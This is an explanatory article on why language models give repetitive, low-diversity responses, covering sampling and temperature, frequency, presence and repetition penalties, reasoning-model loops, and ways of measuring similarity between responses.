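# Repetition and Low Diversity in Language Model Output, and How Varying the Prompt Changes It

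## How a prompt becomes a response, and what happens when it is sent again

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, it produces a response one small piece at a time, selecting each piece partly at random. If a user sends the same prompt a thousand times, the wording of the responses usually varies, but the content often hardly changes. This is a nuisance for anyone who needs many different responses, such as a teacher who wants fifty different exercises.

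In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five versions of one request ("Write a story," "Tell me a story" and so on) to four models, 1,000 times per version for each model. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained a lighthouse and 26.5% contained the name Elias. At least one of just eleven words (three names, seven professions and "lighthouse") appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half of the stories from Anthropic's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". In a collection of 272,600 stories that people had written on Reddit, the word "lighthouse" appeared in 0.09%. That comparison is a bit unfair to the models, since the Reddit writers were answering many different prompts, but this difference seems unlikely to explain all of a gap of several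 hundredfold.

### From scores to text

Models work with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step it takes all the text so far, meaning the prompt plus whatever it has already produced, and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be negative and they don't add up to anything in particular, so a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

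$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that divides the logits. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to one.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a toy customer-support system with a vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for a possible next action. The tokens' logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

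| Next action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A higher temperature moves probability from the favourite towards the others. It never changes their order, because the ratio between any two probabilities is $\exp((z_i - z_j)/T)$, and this stays above one whenever token $i$ has the higher logit. Going the other way, as $T$ approaches zero all the probability ends up on the top token. (At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as an instruction to take the top token every time. The usual name for this is greedy decoding.)

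Many systems also trim the list of tokens before drawing from it. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With $p = 0.8$ and a temperature of 1.0, the first two tokens in the table are kept, since 0.637 + 0.202 = 0.839, and their probabilities become 0.76 and 0.24. Top-k sampling is cruder and keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

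Users can't always adjust these settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists temperature and top-p as unsupported whenever reasoning is on, and users can't turn it off on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic returns an error for non-default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

To draw a token, the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability. It generates a random number in the interval and picks the token whose stretch contains it. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text, which produces different logits. An early token can therefore matter a lot. If a story's opening sentence contains "lighthouse", for example, "keeper" becomes far more likely in the next sentence.

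### The response distribution

Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a complete response. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ consisting of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The response distribution is the full set of these probabilities, one for every possible response to one exact prompt. It is too large to write out, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ possible texts of only twenty tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count. Researchers can instead send the prompt many times and count how often each response appears. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) do this in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treating each response as one realisation of a random variable and grouping responses that mean the same thing.

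Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was asked 50 times at each of two temperatures to name the best music album ever, giving only the band and title. At temperature 0.8, it answered *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 45 runs and *Abbey Road* in the other 5. At temperature 2.0, the split was 41 to 9, and no third album appeared. Fifty runs can't rule out rarer answers, because an album with a probability of 1% would fail to appear in 50 runs about 60% of the time.

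A response distribution is defined for one exact prompt, and two prompts that seem much the same to a person can have different distributions. For example, when Garcia-Lorite and Merino left out the restriction to a single album, the model replied with ranked lists, in which *The Dark Side of the Moon* generally came third or fourth.

When a model reasons before it answers, the software draws the reasoning token by token, just as it draws the answer, and the visible answer depends on that reasoning. The probability of an answer is therefore a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it.

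All these probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model solely to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting base model will continue any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. One part of it, preference training, adjusts the model towards responses that human or automated raters prefer. Post-training is also a large part of why response distributions are so narrow. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that base models give more varied output than the assistants built from them.

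### Asking a second time

Suppose a user likes the first lighthouse story, opens a new session and sends the same prompt in the hope of something else. The model has no record of the first story. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for the interface through which other programs reach Claude, describes that interface as stateless by default, so that a program has to send the entire conversation again with every request. (An optional feature, still in beta, stores a conversation for a few minutes. It saves resending the earlier messages of that conversation and does nothing for a new one.)

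The second response is another draw from the same distribution, independent of the first. If *The Dark Side of the Moon* had a probability of 0.90 the first time, it has the same probability the second time, whatever the first answer was. A human writer who gets the same request twice remembers the first story and will probably avoid repeating it. A model can take the first story into account only if someone adds it to the prompt, and that new prompt has a different response distribution.

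Independence is an assumption here, though a reasonable one. Garcia-Lorite and Merino started every run from a new client with no earlier context, but they note that nobody outside the provider can verify independence through a closed interface. A provider might store and reuse answers, for instance.

Given independence, the chance that two responses match is easy to work out. Both are answer $i$ with probability $p_i \times p_i$, so the probability of a match on any answer is

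$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

If a prompt has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, two independent draws give the same answer with probability 0.90² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815. With twenty equally likely answers, the probability of a match is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. For the two albums, it is 0.82 at the lower temperature and about 0.70 at the higher one.

The difference between the two prompts grows with more draws. Ten draws from the three-answer prompt will contain 1.8 different answers on average, and ten from the twenty-answer prompt will contain 8.0. Even with twenty equally likely answers, ten draws have a 93% chance of repeating at least one, because each draw is independent of the others. Some of the repetition that users see would therefore remain even if every response were equally likely.

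Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, apply the same measure to character names. They calculate the probability that two characters drawn at random from one model's stories share a name. If $c_i$ characters out of $N$ have name $i$, this probability is $\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)/(N(N-1))$, which is the sum of squared proportions corrected for drawing without replacement. Before they tried any remedy, the mean across their tests of 20 models was 7.3%, about what fourteen equally common names would give. They criticize existing prompting remedies as "memoryless and per-request", because the repetition only becomes visible across many requests.

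### What people mean by repetition

People use the word for at least four things, and a cure for one may leave the others untouched.

Within-response repetition means that a single text repeats a phrase or sentence, and a reader can spot it without seeing a second response. The album answers show repetition across runs of one prompt, where each response is fine on its own but the collection is dull. OpenAI warns of something similar in its GPT-6 guide, writing that the model "may use recurring phrases across sessions".

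Repetition also occurs across nearly identical prompts. The five story requests are an artificial example. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes a real one, in which a user asked a chatbot for many versions of one time-travel story. The user supplied the names, the backstories and even particular moments, such as a character buying a scarf, and left the dialogue and most of the prose to the model. Each edited prompt has its own response distribution, but when the edits are small, those distributions may be so close that the responses are much like repeated draws from a single one.

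Finally, different models can resemble each other, though Hamilton and Mimno's counts show that the resemblance is uneven. All four models often mention lighthouses, but most of the names are common in only one model's stories. "Elias" occurs about 10,750 times per million words in the stories from Gemini and 9 times in those from Claude. "Mara" is similarly concentrated in the OpenAI model's stories, and "Elara" in those from the Allen Institute's model. Someone who switched from Gemini to the OpenAI model would see "Elias" much less often. Lighthouses would appear at roughly a third of the rate but would still be common, at 1,300 per million words.

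Published figures don't always distinguish repetition within a response from repetition across runs or across versions of the prompt. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. They report that Gemma 3 27B repeated specific phrases in 64% of its outputs, while 99.5% of the ideas from GPT 5.1 were unique as strings of text. They compared each idea with all of that model's other ideas, so the 64% figure doesn't show which kinds of repetition occurred.

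### Different words, same idea

Determinism means that the same input always gives the same output, and a system can have either determinism or low diversity without the other. The low diversity of these models' output therefore doesn't show that they are close to deterministic.

The random numbers in the sampling step come from an ordinary algorithm that starts from a number called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal explain that if the seed, the model, the prompt and the details of the arithmetic are all fixed, the software will return the same text every time, even at a high temperature. A deterministic system can still produce varied text, because a hundred different seeds could give a hundred very different stories, each exactly repeatable.

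Users can get different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which removes the random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's Qwen3 model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 distinct responses. The responses varied because the server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the machine adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first. After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 responses were identical.

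The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct texts, but all of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place where Feynman was born. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", which are both correct and describe the same birthplace. The chance that two responses picked at random match word for word can't exceed the most common text's share, and that text appeared 78 times, so the chance is less than 8%. Their phrases for the birthplace match 98% of the time, and the birthplace itself always matches.

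## Repetition inside one response, and what frequency and presence penalties do

Repetition can also occur within a single response. In the extreme case, the model loops, producing the same sentence until it reaches its length limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in OpenThinker-3 1.5B, a small open model that reasons before it answers. The model was given a problem from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, about pairing twelve letters into six two-letter words. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then derived several times that each word is a sorted pair of letters, and finally repeated one statement of that fact without stopping.

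The frequency and presence penalty settings make a model less likely to reuse tokens. Some users also expect them to make separate responses differ. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complains that without a presence penalty "outputs are likely going to be more similar than ever". The formulas give little reason to expect the penalties to vary separate responses, and no published experiment seems to have tested this directly.

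### Why loops sustain themselves

Since each token depends on the text before it, a repeated phrase becomes evidence about what comes next. Some passages in training text, such as song choruses and log files, repeat a line many times, and in such a passage a line that has occurred five times is likely to occur a sixth. Pipis and colleagues found that a model's probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop and become increasingly lopsided as it continues. This matters because the length of a loop is very sensitive to the chance of another repetition. If that chance is a constant $q$, the average number of further repetitions is $q/(1-q)$, which is 1 when $q$ is 0.5, 9 when it is 0.9 and 99 when it is 0.99.

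They reproduced the effect in a small model trained from scratch on random walks through simple graphs. At each point the walk could move towards a goal or reset to the start. In one training set, one walk in a thousand only went back and forth between the start and the first junction. These looping examples barely changed the model's behaviour early in a walk, but once the model had looped for a while, its probability of resetting again climbed towards 1. Without the looping examples in training, that probability stayed roughly constant.

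Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to loops in 2020, when they showed that decoding methods that favour the most probable text tend to produce generic, repetitive writing. Later researchers found mechanisms inside the network that copy earlier text. The best known is the induction head, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains as a pair of attention heads, components that draw information from earlier tokens. The pair finds the previous occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. This is usually helpful, because if "Jordan" followed "Michael" earlier in a text, it will probably do so again. But the same circuit can copy a random string of tokens just as well, so it will also copy the last round of a loop. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence for "repetition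 neurons", which often sit downstream of induction heads and amplify their signal.

Other researchers blame repetition in the training text. The two explanations are compatible, and *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites work that connects them, which found that whether induction heads form depends on how often word pairs recur in the training text.

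None of this explains how a loop starts. To investigate, Pipis and colleagues sampled 20 responses per AIME problem at each temperature from open reasoning models. They counted a response as a loop if some 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive units of text) appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. If the smaller model had learned to imitate QwQ-32B perfectly, it would loop just as rarely, so they attribute much of the difference to errors in learning.

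A numerical example illustrates their account of one such error. Suppose that at one point in a proof, the training text takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the correct step from four other plausible ones will divide the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is easy to learn, so it keeps its 30%. Greedy decoding then restates the fact, arrives at much the same point, and restates it again. This fits their finding that OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) also traces loops to points where the reasoning is stuck, and reports that a reflective phrase often comes just before the repetition.

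A model can also loop when every option is equally good. In another version of the graph task, the training walks chose among five routes at random, and the model learned slightly uneven probabilities that tended to persist between visits to the same junction. Its top-ranked choice stayed the same on consecutive visits 80% of the time, and its second-ranked choice 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked choice, so the model can't simply have been copying its last move. When the researchers changed the training walks to slightly disfavour routes already taken, the loops disappeared.

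### Subtracting from a logit, or dividing it

Penalties on repeated tokens try to do something similar while the model is running. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the formula for its two penalties, which in the notation of the softmax is

$$z'_j = z_j - c_j\,\alpha_{\text{freq}} - [c_j > 0]\,\alpha_{\text{pres}}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of times the model has already sampled token $j$, and the bracket equals 1 if that count is above zero and 0 otherwise. The frequency penalty $\alpha_{\text{freq}}$ therefore grows each time the token is used, while the presence penalty $\alpha_{\text{pres}}$ stays the same after the first use.

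With both penalties at 0.5, a token that has appeared twice has its logit reduced by 2 × 0.5 for frequency and 0.5 for presence, or 1.5 in total. At a temperature of 1, its odds relative to any unused token fall to $\exp(-1.5)$, or about 22%, of their original value. If the two tokens had been equally likely, the unused one would now be about four and a half times as likely. The table gives the share of the original odds that remains after different numbers of uses.

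| Times already used | Frequency penalty 0.5 | Presence penalty 0.5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% | 37% |
| 2 | 37% | 61% | 22% |
| 5 | 8% | 61% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 61% | 0.003% |

The frequency penalty causes problems because it also penalizes normal repetition, such as using a comma or the word "the" twenty times in a page of prose.

Open models usually offer a third setting, the repetition penalty, which Keskar and colleagues introduced in 2019. It changes the logit by a factor $\theta$ instead of subtracting a fixed amount. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual form, with typical values of $\theta$ between 1.1 and 1.3:

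$$z'_j = \begin{cases} z_j/\theta & \text{if } z_j > 0 \\ \theta z_j & \text{if } z_j < 0 \end{cases}$$

for every token that has already appeared. The two cases are necessary because dividing a negative logit would raise it: −2.0 divided by 1.2 is about −1.67. (The guide adds that both cases push the logit towards zero. That is a slip, since multiplying −2.0 by 1.2 gives −2.4.)

This penalty ignores how often a token has appeared, so a token used once gets the same penalty as one used fifty times. Its strength also depends on where a model's logits lie, which is not true of the subtractive penalties, so a value that suits one model may be too strong for another. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0, with the leading token 7.4 times as likely as the other. A repetition penalty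 of 1.2 on the leading token lowers 12 to 10, which makes the two tokens equally likely, but it lowers 2 only to 1.67, which leaves the leading token 5.3 times as likely.

The repetition penalty reduces repetition. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) generated text from several open models with and without a penalty of 1.2. The penalised text was much less repetitive by a measure of overlapping phrases. Software that detects machine-written text was also less accurate on it, by up to 38 percentage points.

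### Why the penalties leave separate responses alike

Every request starts with empty counts, so $c_j$ is zero for every token when the model draws its first one, and the formula returns the logits unchanged. The first token therefore has exactly the same probabilities with a presence penalty of 2 as with none. In a short answer, the opening can determine the whole result. If the question is which music album is the best ever and the reply begins with the title, the first word or two determine the album before any penalty could have much effect. In a story, the penalties can reduce how often "lighthouse" or "Elias" recurs, but they don't penalize the first use of either.

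If the software counts reasoning as generated text, a title that the model mentions while reasoning will already be penalized when the answer begins. This could change the answer, and would tend to change it the same way each time.

The penalties apply the same rule to every request, so they replace one response distribution with another, and separate responses are still independent draws from the new one. The formula does not guarantee that the new distribution is wider. Suppose that at some point in a story the candidates are "lighthouse" at 0.6, "tower" at 0.3 and "beacon" at 0.1, that the model has already used "lighthouse" twice, and that both penalties are 0.5. The probability of "lighthouse" falls to 0.25, and the other two words rise proportionally, "tower" to 0.56 and "beacon" to 0.19. The most likely word therefore changes from "lighthouse" to "tower" in every run that reaches this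 point.

Frequency and presence penalties act on tokens, and a synonym is a different token, so the wording can change while the idea stays the same. For example, a keeper who climbs "the tower" is still a lighthouse keeper. Even a trivial variant of a word can be a different token. In OpenAI's example, "ChatGPT is great!" breaks into tokens that include " great" with its leading space. The same word without the space, or with a capital, may have a separate count.

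Some evidence suggests that a model can use new words without producing new ideas. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let groups of three model instances talk to each other for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. The vocabulary kept growing, but the last 500 rounds stayed close in meaning to the first ten.

Penalties might even make two responses more similar, because they lower the probability only of words already used in the same response. If one story has relied on "keeper" and another on "captain", a frequency penalty makes each story less likely to repeat its own word and might lead it to use the other story's word instead. To push the stories apart, the software would need access to the text of both.

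### When earlier responses are in the prompt

A user can give the model its earlier responses by pasting them into the prompt or by asking for another story in the same conversation. Those responses may affect what the model writes, with or without the penalties. The penalties will help only if the software counts tokens in the prompt, and most software doesn't.

OpenAI's formula counts tokens that the model has sampled before the current position. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* and the documentation of vLLM, an open-source engine for running models, describe both penalties as applying to tokens in the generated text. Modular, which makes another such engine, describes its frequency penalty in the same way. OpenAI's wording is slightly ambiguous about earlier responses in a conversation, since the model sampled those too. But when a program resends the whole conversation with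 each request, earlier responses arrive as input, so the natural reading is that their tokens don't count.

OpenRouter's *Parameters*, by contrast, describes all three penalties as acting on tokens that appear in the input. OpenRouter passes requests on to other companies' models, so its description doesn't establish how their software works. Anyone who depends on the difference would need to test it with their provider.

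The repetition penalty is the exception. In vLLM it covers the prompt as well as the generated text, so ten pasted lighthouse stories would lower the logit of "lighthouse" from the first token onwards. If that logit were 12 and the penalty 1.2, the word's odds against an unused word would fall to 14% of their previous value. But the same penalty applies to every other word in those ten stories and to the words of the user's own instructions, so a request for a story about a bicycle makes "bicycle" less likely. The penalty also doesn't depend on how often a word appears, so it penalizes a word that appears in all ten stories no more than a word that appears once.

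In *Creative and Correct*, Blyth, Wagner and Treude (2024) used a more selective method that, unlike ordinary penalties, carries token counts from one request to the next. They took the 100 most common tokens in a model's earlier solutions to a programming task and gave each a negative logit bias, a fixed amount that the software adds to a token's logit throughout the next request. The amount was −7.5 times the token's share of those common tokens, so a token that made up a tenth of them lost 0.75. The method still acts on tokens and can't recognise a synonym.

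### Tests on loops

The standard penalties have a mixed record even at preventing loops, which is their main purpose. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) tested them on two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B, using AIME problems and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They tried frequency penalties from 0 to 1.0 and repetition penalties from 1 to 1.5, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted the responses that fell into loops.

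The frequency penalty failed badly even at low values. With QwQ-32B at a penalty of 0.3 and temperature 0, one token repeated until its penalty grew too large, and then another token did the same. This happens because the model's reasoning can run to several thousand tokens. A common word that has appeared 100 times has lost 30 from its logit, which cuts its odds to about one ten-trillionth of what they were. Spaces, full stops and words like "the" become practically unavailable, and the model has to continue with whatever is left.

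The repetition penalty did better, but even its best setting left loops in up to about 4% of responses at low temperatures. Stronger settings caused much more looping. At the worst settings tested, QwQ-32B looped in 86.9% of GPQA and 90% of AIME responses under the repetition penalty, and in 59.6% and 86.7% under the frequency penalty. AIME accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero at many of the stronger frequency penalties. Raising the penalty to stop a loop may therefore cause more loops.

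Their own remedy, the LZ penalty, is based on repeated sequences instead of single tokens. It uses LZ77, a 1977 method for compressing files, which replaces any stretch of text that has occurred before with a pointer to the earlier copy, giving its distance back and its length. At each step the software calculates how many extra bits the compressor would need for each candidate token. A token that continues a copied stretch needs almost none. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a token that hasn't appeared in the last 512 tokens needs about 17. The software multiplies these bit counts by 0.15 and adds them to the logits, which makes tokens that need many bits more likely relative to tokens that would extend a repetition.

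The values range from about −1 to 17 bits, so the penalty can change the gap between two tokens by at most 18 × 0.15 = 2.7. That cuts the odds to about 7% of what they were, however long the response gets, whereas the frequency penalty has no upper limit. The LZ penalty also weakens as the earlier occurrence gets further back, and disappears once that occurrence is outside the 512-token window. In the tests it reduced loops to practically zero at every temperature without lowering accuracy, and slowed the 32-billion-parameter model by 0.03%. Ginart and colleagues expect it to do less well when the user wants repetition, such as writing the letter "a" 100 times. They didn't test whether it makes separate responses differ, and there is no obvious reason it would, since its window holds only the current text.

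A result from November 2026 shows how much the standard penalties depend on a large vocabulary. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to work with single bytes, which shrank its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. A byte is one English letter, or a third of a typical Chinese character. The converted model repeated an 8-gram in 46% of its answers, compared with 6% for a commercial model on the same questions. Turning on the frequency and presence penalties had no effect.

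The presence penalty fails here because every common byte appears within the first few words. The penalty soon subtracts the same amount from all of them, and a change that is the same for every token doesn't affect the softmax output. Zhang and colleagues give this explanation for both penalties, but it fits the frequency penalty less well, because "e" will have a higher count than "q". On such a vocabulary, the frequency penalty discourages common letters in general, which doesn't help break up a particular looping phrase. Zhang and colleagues report the failure as an observation from a deployed system and give no figures for it.

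They found two things that did help. One was software that cuts off a response after 1,024 consecutive steps of repetition; vLLM has a similar option that ends a response when it detects a repeating pattern. The other was further training against repetition, which reduced the share of bad samples from 11.9% to 0.2%. Most of that reduction was not a real improvement, though, because the model had largely stopped reasoning before it answered.

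### Tests on similarity between responses

Researchers could settle the question by sending one prompt a few hundred times with the penalties at zero and a few hundred more with them on, then comparing how similar the responses in each set are to one another. No published study appears to have done this, although several come close.

Blyth and colleagues varied both penalties while asking GPT-3.5 for ten different solutions to each of 164 programming tasks, and measured how similar the solutions were. A frequency penalty of 2.0 produced the most varied solutions of the 20 configurations in the study's main comparison. Their average similarity was 0.69, where identical programs score 1, and only 4% of pairs counted as near-copies, but only 11% of the solutions were correct. The configuration with the most correct solutions in that comparison asked for them in batches of up to three and used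 the logit bias on earlier tokens. Its solutions were correct 69% of the time and had an average similarity of 0.88.

The model wrote all ten solutions in a single response, so the token counts from the first solution still applied when it wrote the second. The test therefore measured repetition within one response and provides little evidence about re-prompting. Blyth and colleagues also sent the task in a new request for each solution, but only with both penalties at zero.

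There is a further reason to doubt that the variety was worth having. A negative frequency penalty rewards repetition, and if the penalty worked by steering the model to new approaches, a setting of −2.0 should have made the solutions more alike. It made them more varied as well, and less often correct. The likeliest explanation is that both extremes produced broken code, and broken programs differ from each other in many ways. (A penalty of 2.0 wasn't always so destructive. GPT-4 with the same penalty, the logit bias and batches of up to three solutions got 69% right, perhaps partly because shorter responses give the counts less time to build up.)

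Kong and colleagues compared independent runs of their conversing models under 13 interventions, including a decoding method designed to increase diversity and a memory system designed to avoid repetition. Neither of these two reliably made separate runs differ more in meaning. The only intervention that did was a form of training that rewarded diversity, and the transcripts showed that the runs differed because each had degenerated into different repetitive nonsense. This evidence is indirect, since neither the decoding method nor the memory system is a frequency or presence penalty, but it shows that a measure of difference between responses can rise because the responses have got worse.

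Other work assumes that these penalties increase diversity. Google Cloud's documentation describes a positive presence penalty as "increasing the probability of generating more diverse content", which is true of the words within one response but could easily be misread as meaning that separate responses will differ more from each other. In *Self-Regulated Sample Diversity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Frawley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose their own temperature, top-p, frequency penalty and presence penalty for each question, and called all four diversity parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by a few points, but they didn't measure how much the responses varied.

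### Sensible values, and models that refuse them

OpenAI suggests penalties between 0.1 and 1 to reduce repetition somewhat, and warns that values up to 2 can noticeably lower quality. OpenRouter warns that a high repetition penalty can lead to run-on sentences that lack small words. Both problems are expected, because penalties make repeated tokens less likely, and the tokens a text repeats most are the ones its grammar needs. Code is especially vulnerable because a program has to repeat its variable names exactly. Long responses are also especially vulnerable under a frequency penalty, which grows each time a token is repeated.

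Many current models don't accept frequency and presence penalties. OpenAI's page on the penalties still illustrates its other advice with GPT-3.5, and users of OpenAI's newer models report that support varies. According to the forum thread on GPT-5, OpenAI's o1, o3, o4 and GPT-5 reasoning models all reject both penalties. A developer for the web publishing system Drupal, replying to a bug report from siva01, removed the settings for OpenAI's 5.x models because the interface doesn't allow them. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, another user who tried each parameter on the non-reasoning model gpt-5-chat-latest reports that it accepted both penalties. A user in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* says that more of the newer reasoning models now accept the penalties when reasoning effort is set to "none", although OpenAI hasn't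 documented this. These are reports from individual users, and the behaviour may change from one model to the next.

Other providers also differ in which penalties users can set. Kimi's *Model Parameter Reference* lists both penalties as fixed at 0 for Kimi K2.6, while older Kimi models let users change them. Google Cloud documents both penalties and allows frequency penalties from −2.0 to just under 2.0. People who run open models on their own machines with vLLM can use all three kinds of penalty.

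A downloaded model can come with a repetition penalty already set, so users may also be applying one without knowing it. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct has a default repetition penalty of 1.1, which affected an experiment where researchers repeatedly trained the model on its own output. With the default penalty, the model's vocabulary shrank over nine generations, but it used the remaining words more evenly. When the penalty was switched off, the vocabulary still shrank, and the model used the remaining words less evenly.

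## How alike separate responses are, and how that is measured

To tell whether a new setting or prompt makes responses more varied, researchers need to measure how alike separate responses are. The several available measures can give contradictory results for the same set of responses. Much of the disagreement over how repetitive language models are is about which measure to trust and what to compare its results with.

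### Ways to measure likeness

Suppose a model answers the request "Write a metaphor about time" four times, with these invented results:

| Response | Idea |
|---|---|
| Time is a river that carries everything away. | River |
| Time is a thief that carries everything away. | Thief |
| The hours flow past us towards the sea. | River |
| Our days run downstream and never turn back. | River |

Counting exact duplicates is the simplest approach, and here there are none. The method works well for short answers such as names and album titles. In longer text, a single changed comma makes a response count as new, so exact matching misses nearly all repetition of ideas. Haase and colleagues found that 99.5% of the uses GPT 5.1 suggested for a plastic bottle were unique strings, but this is weak evidence of variety.

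N-gram overlap compares runs of $n$ consecutive words. With $n = 2$, each of the two sentences ending in "carries everything away" contains seven word pairs. They share five of their nine distinct pairs, so their Jaccard index (shared items divided by all distinct items) is 5/9, or 0.56. No other two sentences in the table share a word pair, so the average overlap across the six pairings is only 0.09. By this measure the set looks very varied, and the only two responses that look alike use different metaphors, a river and a thief. BLEU and ROUGE, scores designed for translations and summaries, have the same weakness because they also compare wording rather than meaning.

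Embedding similarity is an attempt to compare meaning instead. A separate model converts each text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The similarity of two lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Lists that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. A good embedding model will place "flow past us towards the sea" near "river", although the phrases share no important words. But it will also place the river metaphor fairly near the thief metaphor, since both are short and about time. The scale also differs between embedding models, so a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning.

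Alternatively, a person or a language model can read the responses and sort them by idea, which here gives three rivers and one thief. The effective number then summarises how the responses are spread over the ideas. If idea $i$ has share $p_i$, the effective number is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Shares of 0.75 and 0.25 give 1.75, so the four responses are about as varied as 1.75 equally common ideas. The result would be 1 if all four responses used the river idea, and 4 if each used a different idea.

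The effective number of ideas comes closest to what most users mean by variety, but someone has to decide what counts as the same idea. A river and a tide could be one idea or two. The number also doesn't show how evenly responses are spread across ideas. It is 2.0 when two ideas each appear in half the responses, and also when one idea appears in 85% and six others appear in 2.5% each.

Similarity measures also give conflicting results on real responses. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), Qiu, Hu and colleagues collected 30 responses to each of 279 prompts from each of 18 models. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt had an average embedding similarity of 0.90, but an average BLEU score of only 0.16.

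They also had eight people rate how alike 90 pairs of responses were, and compared the ratings with 25 automatic measures. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. BLEU reached 0.54, so word overlap works better in practice than the invented metaphors suggest, presumably because real responses that share an idea usually share some wording too. Matching the responses sentence by sentence with the same embedding model reached 0.61. Embedding similarity had almost no correlation with the ratings of form (0.14), while a simple check of whether both responses used lists reached 0.59. Ninety pairs are too few to rank the measures precisely, but one pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85 even though the raters gave it only 2 out of 5 for overall likeness.

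*GENIE* (2026), which proposes a new measure of novelty for creative writing, reports similar problems with existing measures of creativity, diversity and novelty. These measures either capture irrelevant properties of the text or are sensitive to changes in wording.

### The Artificial Hivemind results

The best-known measurements of how alike responses are use embeddings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, and chose 100 of them to test. Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. For each combination of model and request, the researchers averaged the similarity over all 1,225 pairs of responses. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of these combinations and 0.9 in 44%.

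Different models also gave similar responses to the same request, with the average similarity between two models ranging from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose responses averaged 81% similarity, both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" when describing a set of iPhone cases. Two models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and probably shared much of their training.

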